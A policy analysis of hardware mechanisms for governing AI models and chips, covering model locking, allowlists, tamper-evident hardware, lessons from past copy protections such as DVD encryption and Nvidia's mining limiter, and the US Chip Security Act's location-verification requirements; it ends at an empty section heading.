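Encryption can also tie models to verified hardware. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a method they call model locking, in which chips encrypt a model's weights during training and the weights never leave the chips in readable form. The developer can train and test the model on its own hardware, but needs a decryption key from an oversight body to deploy it anywhere else. That body could be a national regulator or several parties acting together.

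Locking scrambles a model so that it is useless on chips without the key. Chips therefore don't need to recognize unapproved models, as they must to enforce an allowlist. Locking also keeps the model from running on unverified hardware, where an allowlist has no effect.

Petrie and colleagues note that developers could distribute such a model widely while ensuring that it always runs with certain safeguards. Anyone could download the file, but only approved chips could run it. Erlangen could still fine-tune a locked model if the rules allowed this on approved chips, and the adapted version would also be encrypted. But researchers could not inspect the weights or move them to hardware of their choice, so the model would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense.

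Locking does nothing about weights that are already public. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that a developer can also misuse its own model. If even one readable copy leaks, people can share it as easily as any other file. Locking makes most sense for future models whose developers want to keep control of them or have to.

### Two individuals' proposals from 2026

Two proposals from 2026 would make chips refuse models directly. Both come from individuals writing online, and neither is an engineering design like those from RAND or Petrie and colleagues.

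One proposal, posted on a discussion forum, would have GPUs refuse to load any model without a safety certificate. The author compares this to the certificates behind HTTPS, which websites obtain from recognised authorities so that browsers will trust them. The check would go into Nvidia's driver software, perhaps as part of the next version of CUDA, the company's platform for programming its GPUs. New GPUs tend to need recent versions of CUDA, so the author expects the check to reach the hardware that runs the most powerful future models.

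The comparison with HTTPS has limits. An authority can issue ordinary web certificates automatically because it confirms only that the applicant controls a web address, not that the site is honest. The browser's check also protects its user, whereas the GPU's check would restrain its owner. That makes the driver a poor place for the check, because it runs on the owner's processor and, as Petrie and Aarne note, software is easy to modify or replace. Signed firmware would be more secure, but it would still have to recognise the model.

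The other is "Verified Open Weights", by the Substack writer andrekramermsc. Chips would calculate a checksum of a model's weights and refuse to run or train the model unless its developer had published the weights, or the changes made to them since the last publication. Continued training would also need approval from several parties, such as a quorum of three. The aim is to prevent secret AI development without giving control to a central licensing body.

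This is also an allowlist, but models get onto it by being public. The rule would favour open-weight models and shut down closed ones like Claude, unless their owners released them. One commenter objected that closed models can be safer because the company watches for misuse, and cited a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic detected from patterns of use. Another asked about the risk of making all weights public. The author replied that "publicly accessible" doesn't have to mean equally accessible to everyone, and that the scheme could start more modestly by confirming that a service is running the model it claims to run.

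The modest version is close to what attestation and recomputation could already support. The full version would require the hospital to publish weights trained on patient letters. It would also have to allow unpublished weights for some period, because every training step creates new weights and the chip could not otherwise train anything.

### What approval would have to mean

An approved program can run an unapproved model, which is a problem for all the designs that approve particular models. If the authority approves one version of PyTorch, a free software library that many researchers use to build and run neural networks, that version's hash is the same whether it then loads Meta's weights or the hospital's. The authority therefore has to approve the data as well as the program. But weather forecasting and medical imaging also involve multiplying large blocks of numbers, so a user could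 describe a model's weights as data for one of those.

One option is to approve only sealed programs, which accept only listed weights. This would suit a company that serves a few fixed models to millions of people, but a university group that writes new code every day would lose most of the value of its chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest more flexible options. Developers could write their models through a special interface that blocks forbidden work, or software could scan their code and monitor its use. Alternatively, developers could make specific claims about their work for the hardware to check. Petrie and Aarne leave accurate automated checking to future research.

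Modified copies need a new approval after every retraining. FlexHEG could partly solve this problem, because a guarantee processor could require a standard set of safety tests and sign the results on site. A hospital, for example, could get its model certified without sending the weights or patient data outside the building. This works only for tests that a machine can run and score without supervision, and the hospital would have to repeat them for every version.

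A simpler answer, suggested in the driver proposal, is to apply the rule only to very capable models, those at or above ASL-3. Anthropic's safety policy uses that level for models whose capabilities call for stronger protections. Erlangen's eight-billion-weight model would fall far below any such threshold, and so would most of the two million models on Hugging Face. This seems to meet the objection about innocent users better than any of the technical fixes.

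However, a chip can't determine a model's capability from its file. It could count the weights, but that is a rough guide at best. FlexHEG processors could do better for models trained under the scheme. Each chip would pass on a signed record of the computation behind its results, and the final certificate might show that the model with a given hash took less than a certain amount of computation to train. A chip could then exempt the model automatically. But the open-weight models already in circulation have no such records. Exempting all of them would let dangerous models through, while refusing them all would block the hospital's model again.

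An authority also has to decide what "safe" means before it signs a certificate. Whether an approval is right depends on the tests behind it, and Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that tests for dangerous capabilities miss failures nobody has thought of.

The usual reply is to certify something narrower than safety. The driver proposal acknowledges that judging safety is an unsolved problem and suggests certifying integrity instead, so that chips run only the versions that AI companies originally released. This is easy to check, but it would accept an original model with weak safeguards and reject the hospital's harmless copy. Because the rule would also burden researchers and hobbyists, the proposal limits it to very capable models. Verified Open Weights avoids judging safety altogether, but a model built to help with weapons would qualify as soon as somebody published it. Listing the tests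 a model has passed would be more honest than certifying it as safe, though someone would still have to choose the tests and the pass mark.

### Tamper-proof and tamper-evident hardware

A chip can reliably refuse an unapproved model only if its hardware protections hold. Researchers have repeatedly defeated the protections of current trusted execution environments, as Ansari recounts.

O'Gara and colleagues call hardware tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the skill and money to interfere with it successfully. Tamper-evident hardware can be interfered with, but an inspector will notice quickly and cheaply, as with a broken seal on a medicine bottle. Tamper-respondent hardware, such as FlexHEG's self-disabling enclosure, reacts to interference by erasing keys or shutting down.

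Ansari argues that tamper-evident hardware is the right standard for AI governance. He compares it to nuclear safeguards, where the International Atomic Energy Agency relies on seals, accounts and inspections to expose cheating. CNAS treats tamper-evident hardware as a realistic intermediate step, to be followed by tamper-proof chips that need fewer inspections.

But evidence of tampering deters only people who fear being caught. Petrie and Aarne consider it sufficient for verifying what chips have done. A rule that chips must refuse unapproved models is a promise about what chips will do in future, and for such promises Petrie and Aarne want tampering to disable the chip. Otherwise the owner could openly break the seal and keep using the chip.

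Inspections also work much better against large violations than small ones. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and an inspector examines 300 at random. If the operator has altered 100 of them, the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the operator has altered only two, enough to hold Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model in its 4-bit form, the chance falls to about 6%. Tamper-evident seals could therefore support a ban on secret large-scale training, but they would do little to stop someone from running a downloaded model.

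Tamper-respondent hardware doesn't depend on inspections, but a false alarm can destroy an expensive chip. If that happened to one chip in a thousand each year, a cluster of 10,000 would lose ten. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alerts could disrupt training in a large cluster.

### How long it would take

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. He based the ratings on published work, not his own tests. The enforcement measures he considers deployable today are mostly administrative, such as export controls and cloud companies denying service to customers. He rates those that act inside the chip as less ready.

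| Design | Ansari's rating | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Licences built on existing attestation | Near-term; requires research and development to resist determined attackers | Within a year for a firmware version, as Al Ramiah and colleagues report |
| Off-switches in the chip's circuits | Requires research and development | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years of deployment |
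| FlexHEG | Requires research and development | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development, according to Petrie and Aarne |
| Locked weights | Not rated separately | 1 to 5 years, as Al Ramiah and colleagues report |

Under one proposed scheme, several parties must jointly approve each training run. Ansari classifies this as speculative. He also calls remote disabling of chips politically speculative, since many states would object to someone else having that control.

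CNAS's January 2024 report estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to add adequate hardware security. Ansari repeats this estimate and adds the same research team's estimate of about four more years for widespread deployment, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. A programme that started in October 2026 would therefore finish between 2032 and 2034.

Petrie and Aarne used a different method. They allowed 1 to 4 years to add the hardware to all leading chip designs and then, based on figures from the research institute Epoch AI, another 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to make the previous generation useless for frontier development. The two estimates agree fairly well, but neither is based on experience of building such a system.

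Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. Anything built into the chip now looks very unlikely to meet that 2027 date. In July 2026, Ma and Forzani still described enforcement mechanisms as largely policy proposals. A retrofitted device or a firmware update could be ready sooner, but with weaker security.

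Both estimates also use a cutoff that suits rules about training better than rules about open weights. Petrie and Aarne count an old chip as displaced once it is no longer useful for frontier development, but it can keep running downloaded models for as long as it works.

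## How well have earlier hardware locks and copy protections held?

Nobody has yet built a chip that enforces a model allowlist, so the best evidence about how long such a chip would resist attack comes from older locks. The closest match is a limiter that Nvidia put on its graphics cards in 2021. Other useful cases are DVD encryption, a failed US bill and a games console that resisted attackers for twelve years.

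### DVD encryption

A digital copy of a film is as good as the original, so film studios were reluctant to sell digital films without protection. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), electronics and computer companies helped the studios develop the Content Scramble System (CSS) in mid-1996. CSS encrypted the film on each disc, and only a player with the right secret keys could play it. Manufacturers paid a fee for the keys, and they had to keep the keys secret and prevent their players from sending films to a recording device.

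Film studios began releasing DVDs in 1997, and the discs' encryption held for between two and three years. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online produced DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption. By the end of 1999 hundreds of websites were offering the program. The studios sent letters demanding its removal, but some sites refused, and in January 2000 the studios sued. They won an order that barred one magazine publisher from posting the program or knowingly linking to it. By the time the appeals court upheld that order in November 2001, the program had been widely available for almost two years.

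The court record suggests that Johansen wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, an operating system with no licensed player, rather than to get free films. A lock that interferes with legitimate uses gives skilled people a reason to break it, and a model allowlist would give them the same reason if it refused the Erlangen hospital's letter-writing model.

CSS was still a commercial success. It gave the studios enough confidence to release their films, and in 2000, the year after the break, DVDs brought one studio about 35% of its worldwide revenue from film distribution. Slow networks helped too. The trial court found that sending a decrypted film took from three minutes to six hours even at typical university speeds, and most homes had much slower connections.

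### Why one copy is enough

In 2002 four Microsoft employees set out a general argument about why copy protection fails. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, use "darknet" to mean all the ways people share files, from swapping discs with friends to using services like Napster. They start from three assumptions:

- Some of the people who receive a widely distributed file will have it in a form they can copy.
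- People will copy it if they can and if it interests them.
- Fast connections link these people to one another.

Suppose that ten million people buy a film and that one buyer in a million is able and willing to remove its protection. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 ≈ 99.995%

Once one person breaks the lock, that person's copy can supply everyone else. Making the lock ten times harder to break lowers the chance that someone will break it to about 63%, but the studio faces that risk again with every film.

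A protection is less likely to hold if the first person to break it publishes a tool instead of a film. Biddle and colleagues call this "break once, break everywhere". They give CSS as a clear example, since the knowledge needed to defeat it spread through websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts.

Courts can slow the sharing. They had already closed the central music servers and effectively closed Napster, whose searchable index was an easy legal target. Even Gnutella, which had no central server, got most of its files from a tiny fraction of its users, which made those users worth suing. But Biddle and colleagues expected that if the public networks disappeared, people would share files within groups of friends and coworkers. Popular files would still spread, because most people belong to several such groups.

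The paper is less absolute than its reputation suggests. It argues that a lock's value depends on how well connected the copiers are. Even sophisticated protection is useless if sharing is instant and universal, but even a weak lock works very well if people share only within isolated groups. Existing protection systems typically lasted "months to years", although the paper adds that few people had much interest in what those systems protected. It also suggests that products sold to companies faced less of a threat, because companies mostly try to obey the law and watch their own networks.

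### A lock in every device

By the time the paper appeared, some American legislators wanted to require copy protection in the machines themselves. The U.S. Senate's *Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act* (2002), which Senator Fritz Hollings introduced with five co-sponsors, would have banned the sale of any "digital media device" without approved security technology. The bill defined a device as any hardware or software that reproduced copyrighted works in digital form, displayed or played them, or retrieved them and passed them on, which covers practically every computer.

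The bill would have given manufacturers, consumer groups and copyright owners a year to agree on a standard. If they failed, the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, would have written one. The bill exempted devices consumers had already bought, so unlocked computers would have stayed in use until they wore out.

The devices would also have needed to distinguish lawful from unlawful copying. The bill protected people's right to record television programmes at home and told the standard-setters to take account of fair use, the legal exception for purposes such as criticism and teaching. *Copyright Law* (Jeweler, 2005), a report for Congress, points out that the bill didn't expressly address how the technology would allow for this. A regulator that wants to stop dangerous models without stopping the hospital's model has a similar problem.

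Biddle and colleagues saw the bill as a step towards devices that look for hidden marks in files and refuse to play unauthorised copies. They expected this to fail. A player that refuses some files is less useful than one that plays everything, so manufacturers would adopt the technology only if the law made them. Attackers would then defeat the hardware within days of its release, though customers would expect to keep it for years.

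The bill never reached a technical test. CCIA (2002), a computer industry association, opposed it the next day and predicted a "freeze in innovation". Disney and News Corp. wanted technology companies to accept copy protection, but Patrick Leahy, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, thought legislating at that point would be "a disaster", according to Next TV's *Leahy*. The session ended in November 2002 without a law, and *Congress Adjourns, Digital Copyright Fight Remains* (Mark, 2002) reported that the next chairman of Hollings's committee was also said to oppose such a plan. In January 2003, the record industry's trade association agreed with two technology groups not to seek government mandates, according to a New York Times report quoted in a mailing-list exchange with Declan (2003).

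Congress had passed a narrower mandate ten years earlier. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required digital audio recorders to include a system that let people copy an original recording but not make copies of the copy. Jeweler explains that manufacturers also had to pay royalties on each sale, but in return were protected from copyright lawsuits. The law didn't cover songs on computer hard drives. By 1998 people were sharing music through computers, so copiers no longer needed the machines the mandate covered.

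This suggests that legislators find it easier to require a lock on a specialised product whose makers get something in return. Data-centre AI chips fit that description better than computers in general did. But a narrow rule would not cover other machines that can do the same job, such as the gaming cards that already run small models.

### Every program except one

In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk to a hacker conference, the novelist and campaigner Cory Doctorow (2011) argued that mandates like Hollings's rest on a misunderstanding of computers. Legislators can ban hands-free phones from cars, and the cars will still work. But nobody knows how to make a wheel that works for everyone except bank robbers. A computer is more like the wheel, because it can run any program written for it, and engineers have no way to build one that runs every program except a forbidden one.

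Doctorow said that a company asking for a computer that does only one job gets a complete computer with extra software that stops the owner from using the rest. His worst example was Sony, which shipped six million music CDs with software that secretly installed itself on customers' computers, blocked attempts to read the songs and hid itself. He expected other industries to want similar controls as computers became part of cars, medical devices and laboratories, and he admitted that some future programs would frighten him too.

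Rice's theorem, from 1953, gives this argument some support. It shows that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property. But a lock doesn't need such a procedure if it blocks every program that hasn't been approved. Engineers can build a computer that works this way, though owners who write their own programs couldn't run them without approval.

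Nvidia's limiter was close to a direct test of Doctorow's claim. In 2020 and 2021, gamers couldn't find graphics cards because people were buying them up to "mine" Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid them for performing huge numbers of repetitive calculations. Nvidia responded with Lite Hash Rate (LHR), a limiter that detected mining and slowed it without slowing games. It appeared first on the RTX 3060 and later on other models, according to Shacknews' *NVIDIA removes its Lite Hash Rate crypto limiter from RTX 30-series GPUs*.

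Nvidia needed almost no outside cooperation because it designed the chips and wrote the software that controlled them. Mining was also easy to target because miners ran a few well-known calculations repeatedly, with heavy and distinctive use of memory. According to Guru3D's *In the latest driver, NVIDIA removes the hashrate limiter for RTX 30-series*, the limiter affected all memory-intensive mining, so it didn't need to distinguish between currencies. A model allowlist would have to make a much finer distinction, between the hospital's version of Llama and Meta's.

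The limiter failed anyway. Guru3D reports that mining software developers quickly got round it and eventually unlocked the cards completely. Nvidia also accidentally released a driver without the limiter, and miners had already shared copies by the time it withdrew the driver, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022).

Cards whose limiter still worked mined at about half speed, which must have put off some buyers. Guru3D adds that the full unlocking briefly affected card prices, so the limiter had probably been holding back some demand. But TechPowerUp credits the end of the shortage to a crash in cryptocurrency prices and to Ethereum's switch on 15 September 2022 to a system that needs no mining. The next month Nvidia removed the limiter in a routine driver update without announcing it, and PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless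 crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* tested the new driver on its own card.

The limiter's failure is weak evidence that a better-protected lock would also fail. One faulty release from Nvidia was enough to disable the limiter, whereas a design like FlexHEG would require several parties to sign any change. Nvidia also had little to lose if the limiter failed, since a card sold to a miner was still a sale. TechPowerUp describes the limiter's removal as an attempt to clear unsold stock. A chip company would have the same mixed incentives when enforcing a model allowlist unless the law made failure expensive.

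### A console that lasted twelve years

Modern games consoles are general-purpose computers whose makers restrict what they can run. Microsoft's Xbox One, released in November 2013, ran only games that Microsoft had approved and signed. No one publicly broke this protection until March 2026, when the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a successful attack at a conference. Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived* (2026) contrasts this with earlier consoles such as Sony's PSP, whose protection hackers broke while it was still on sale.

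The attack works only on the original version of the console. Microsoft can't repair the flaw with an update, but TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* describes the attack as too complex for widespread use and more likely to help researchers than pirates. By the time the console was hacked, Microsoft had been selling its next generation of consoles for more than five years, and the lock had held through the period when most of the games earned their money.

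This is the best example for people who think hardware locks can work. Microsoft designed the console, decided which games to sign and ran the online service that many of those games depended on. It could change all three together, and it earned money from the games, so it had a strong reason to keep the lock working. Pure Xbox notes that the security team set out from the start to do better than on previous Xboxes.

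The Xbox One is also an unusual case. TechSpot calls it a "remarkable exception" in console security, and attackers had defeated its predecessor, the Xbox 360, years earlier. The Xbox One didn't sell particularly well either, as OpenCritic points out in *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft's "Most Secure Product Ever"*, and a less popular console may attract fewer attackers. But the article also says that Microsoft's boasts about security attracted hackers.

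Few people needed to break the locks on an Xbox, because anyone who wanted to run their own software could buy an ordinary PC. A strict line between verified and unverified AI hardware would have to remove that alternative. Researchers, companies and hospitals would all depend on the locked machines, and many more people would have a serious reason to unlock them.

### What carries over to AI chips

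Once one owner unlocks a film, everyone can get a copy, but unlocking an AI chip frees only that chip's computing power. If one owner in a million did it, ten out of ten million chips would be unlocked. People can copy the instructions for unlocking a chip, but they still have to do the work on each one.

The work needed to unlock a set of chips depends on the flaw being exploited. If each chip takes a skilled technician one day, the two H200s that can hold Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model in 4-bit form would take two days, but a cluster of 10,000 chips would keep 40 technicians busy for a working year. An authority would have a good chance of noticing the larger job. However, if the flaw is in software that every chip shares, a single program could unlock the whole cluster in an afternoon, much as a single program unlocked DVDs. If the flaw is in the circuits, the manufacturer may not be able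 to repair chips it has already sold. The most valuable property of a chip lock is therefore that breaking one chip doesn't help much with breaking the next.

Locks do delay copying, even if they eventually fail. CSS, the encryption on DVDs, held for more than two years, and the Xbox One's protections held for twelve. Even two years would be useful to a company that keeps its weights encrypted on approved chips, but open-weight competitors are only months behind and might make the lock irrelevant before anyone breaks it.

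The film studios began with encrypted discs, so someone had to produce the first unprotected copy. Published weights lack even this initial protection. Meta, for example, publishes unprotected files on the first day. Its largest Llama 3.1 model is 810 gigabytes and takes just under two hours to download over a one-gigabit connection, which is within the range of download times that the court found for films in 2000.

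A chip lock can still restrict which devices are able to use a copied file. Biddle and colleagues list five things that file sharing needs, and one is a device that can use the copy. In 2002 this was easy to meet, because any home computer could play a song. Much the same is true of small AI models today. The largest models need more than a home computer, so control over hardware could still limit who runs them, even though anyone can download the files.

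## What are governments now requiring chips to prove?

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, is the proposed rule closest to becoming law. It would require a way to check that exported AI chips have not ended up in China or another restricted country, and does not cover which models the chips run. In early December 2026 the bill was not yet law, but congressional leaders had reportedly agreed to include it in Congress's annual defence package.

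The bill is meant to stop smuggling. Exporters need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, to sell advanced AI chips to China, but a company in a third country can buy the chips legally and send them on to China. Ansari points out that export controls rely on officials being able to check who uses a chip after the sale and notice when it is diverted, but provide no means of doing either.

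### What the bill would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the first version of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), in May 2025. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. The version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is longer and less strict than the first. Commerce would have to study the options and report to Congress within 210 days, propose rules within 270 days and issue final rules within a year. If the bill became law in late December 2026, those deadlines would fall in July, September and December 2027.

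Under the final rules, every covered chip that goes to a foreign country, or changes hands within one, would need a "chip security mechanism", which is any way to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. Those destinations are countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, and any others that Commerce names. The rules might also require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip has stayed out of those countries, or when there is evidence of tampering. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March version in which the rules had to include this duty, but by June the wording was that they "may" include it.

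The bill covers data-centre chips and the computers built around them. It excludes ordinary processors, network switches and anything not designed or marketed for data centres. The gaming card used for the London scan reports would therefore be exempt, and the Erlangen hospital's workstation cards probably would be too. The bill also doesn't apply to chips inside the United States, so the same H200 would need a security mechanism in Malaysia but not in Virginia.

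The mechanism doesn't have to be part of the chip. The bill lists several that Commerce could accept:

- periodic inspections or inventories at the customer's approved site
- periodic statements from an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips
- a signal between the chip and a trusted server, using secure software or firmware

Commerce could also approve other methods and set different ones for different regions or companies. The company statements that the bill calls "attestations" are assurances from people, unlike the signed reports that a chip produces about itself. An American cloud company could satisfy the rule with paperwork, without its chips proving anything, if it kept continuous control of them, including their repair and disposal.

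Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, objects that "periodic" inspections are too predictable, because a cheater can hide violations before the inspectors arrive. Nuclear inspectors make surprise visits for this reason. Chip smuggling usually leaves hardware missing, so the cheater would have to bring the chips back or fill the racks with borrowed ones. An inspector who checked each chip's signed identity would detect the borrowed ones, but one who only counted the hardware might not.

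Commerce would have few people to run the scheme, whichever method it chose. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the House Foreign Affairs Committee's version of the bill would add work for ten full-time employees and cost $12 million through 2031. That would cover writing rules, processing licences, finding unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress. The companies that sell and operate the chips would therefore do most of the checking.

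### What Congress took out

The original Senate bill would have had Commerce study "workload verification methods" and ways to change how illegally acquired chips work. Both might eventually have led to chips that report or block certain work. Neither appears in the June 2026 text. Commerce could still study them under a general heading for any other method of preventing unauthorised use, but Congress would no longer be asking it to.

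The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a redraft from July 2025, had already moved in this direction. It added the list of acceptable methods and a clause about kill switches, which turn a chip off remotely, and geofencing, which stops it working outside a permitted area. Under that clause, which remains in the June text, nothing in the bill directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's function. The June text treats physical changes to the hardware for location checks the same way. The clause doesn't ban kill switches, but Commerce couldn't claim that the act had told it to require them.

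These changes probably helped the bill's chances. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a report carried by Senator Jim Banks' office, said senators would add the bill to their version of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, along with the AI Overwatch Act and another bill restricting sales to China.

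On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the three bills the last approval they needed to be included in the final package, according to the journalist Maggie Eastland. Her sources said the bills had changed minimally and the package could come out within days. Both chambers still had to pass it and the president had to sign it. Eastland notes that Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century, so the package is likely to become law, though the final wording may differ from the June text.

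### Turning a delay into a distance

The signal is the only method on the list that requires evidence from the chip itself. A trusted server measures how long the chip takes to return a signed reply and uses the delay to calculate the chip's maximum distance from the server.

At the full speed of light, a 10-millisecond round trip allows a distance of 1,500 kilometres. Light in optical fibre is slower and covers only about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes t milliseconds over fibre, the chip's distance d from the server is at most

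d = 200 × t / 2 = 100t kilometres

The same 10 milliseconds therefore mean the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A verifier who can't rule out a radio link, which is faster than fibre, has to use the wider limit.

Suppose an exporter has a licence to send chips to Singapore, and a server there receives a reply from one of them in 10 milliseconds. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds over fibre, or 17 over any link at all. The chip therefore can't be in Hong Kong or any city on the Chinese mainland, but it could be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta, which are both within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore. If the server were in Hanoi, a 10-millisecond reply would be nearly useless for ruling out China, because the border is less than 200 kilometres away.

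More servers narrow the area. If two servers 1,500 kilometres apart receive replies in 10 and 8 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the first and 800 kilometres of the second. The region that fits both limits is 300 kilometres wide and nearly 1,000 long, which is small enough to separate some countries but not to find a building.

Real replies also take longer than the formula's ideal time because cables take detours, routers delay traffic and the chip needs time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the radius. A fast reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a reply that takes 40 milliseconds could come from a chip 4,000 kilometres away or from one in the next street on a busy network. The June text therefore requires Commerce to allow reasonable time for someone to check or repair the mechanism before a failure has to be reported to BIS.

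Putting a relay next to the server doesn't help a smuggler who lacks the chip's key, because the relay still has to wait for the real chip to respond. A simpler way to cheat is to keep the chip offline. Nobody will find the lack of a response suspicious without a list of the chips that should be responding. The bill would let Commerce keep such a list, with each chip's location and current user, but wouldn't require it to. Rehman thinks the list should be compulsory, partly because the records could later help verify a treaty.

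Even a perfect location check cannot show who is using a chip or which model is running on it. Some Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres abroad instead of importing chips, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, and the Commerce Department has begun to restrict this separately.

### Is tracking feasible?

When lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, they said the technology already existed. But in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

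Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor of the House bill, says Nvidia's own staff told him that chip tracking is feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises his November interview with MIT Technology Review. He recalled that the staff's reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

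Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account of a private conversation is fairly weak evidence. Nvidia's own product is stronger evidence. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that data-centre operators install to monitor their GPUs. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an open-source program on each server reads data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes how Nvidia's software estimates a chip's location from these readings and from network delays.

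The software monitors chips but can't turn them off. It was optional at first, and Jacobs judged in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to reduce smuggling much because operators could decline to install it. But by November 2026, Nvidia reportedly required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol before they could become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips.

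On 30 November Nvidia went further and announced that all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use the software. It lets customers show BIS which chips they have and where. Nvidia also plans to visit sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the system already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but that Nvidia has announced no penalties for companies that refuse. TecnoAndroid adds that Nvidia gave no timetable and didn't say how it would verify locations during audits.

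The announcement came just before Nvidia's chief executive faced questions in Congress about the company's compliance with export controls. Reuters called it a notable shift for a company that had long resisted tighter controls. It also weakens the industry's objection, since Nvidia is now imposing on some customers much the same tracking that its trade group had called potentially infeasible.

Still, the trade group may have a point about "untested". Software can easily locate an honest customer's chips, but the bill asks for reliable evidence of illegal diversion, and the person running the software may be the smuggler. TecnoAndroid reports that, for Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, Fleet Intelligence can confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine and correctly configured. It also works on older Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200, but without that check. Nvidia has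 confirmed that the tool could show which country a chip is in, but wouldn't elaborate when Reuters asked whether it could prevent smuggling.

Foster also plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have an operating licence, verified before the chip can connect. This would add a power to refuse the connection, which the Chip Security Act lacks. However, Newsroom America describes the licence as applying to the chip, not the model.

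### China's objections

China has treated tracking as a security threat. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. According to Jacobs, the fact that Fleet Intelligence cannot disable a chip is partly a response to such fears. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that Beijing has also repeatedly denounced the three bills in the defence package as attempts to weaponise trade and technology.

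China's suspicion matters mainly if customers in other countries come to share it and have an alternative supplier, since the most advanced chips covered by the bill can't legally go to China anyway. The June text allows for this possibility. Commerce would assess foreign competitors every year, and could waive the requirements if it found that they put an undue burden on American companies, that other export powers had failed to deal with a large supply of untracked foreign chips, and that the requirements no longer served national security. Such a waiver is reasonable for a trade measure, but it would be a bad fit for a strict line between verified and unverified hardware, because the requirements could lapse just as unverified hardware became plentiful.

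### Rules about models still depend on what companies report

No government appears to require chips to report which models they run or to block any of them. Rules about models apply to developers instead. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 American order required developers to report large training runs, until another order revoked it in January 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but only if their developers agree. Ansari found in April 2026 that all three had relied on companies' own figures for computing power and had no independent technical way to check them.

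Location records could help regulators check claims about training, although the Chip Security Act was not designed for that purpose. An H100 in practice performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 10,000 of them would reach the European threshold in about 29 days, while 1,000 would need more than nine months. A regulator that knew a company had only 1,000 H100s could reject a claim that the company had trained a model of that size on them in a month, or become suspicious if such a model appeared. This works only for training, because even a complete register of chip locations would not show which downloaded models the chips were running.

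## What could still run on hardware outside the rules?

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with roughly the computing power of 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). None of these chips can detect and block an unapproved model. Even if every new chip covered by the scheme could do so perfectly from tomorrow, people could still run downloaded models on chips already sold, chips from countries outside the scheme and gaming cards.

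Epoch AI counts computing power in H100-equivalents, which compare chips by how much arithmetic they can do per second. Installing chips takes time, so perhaps only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million were running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 finding that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, which suggests a total of about 50 million by the end of 2026.

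### Chips sold before any lock

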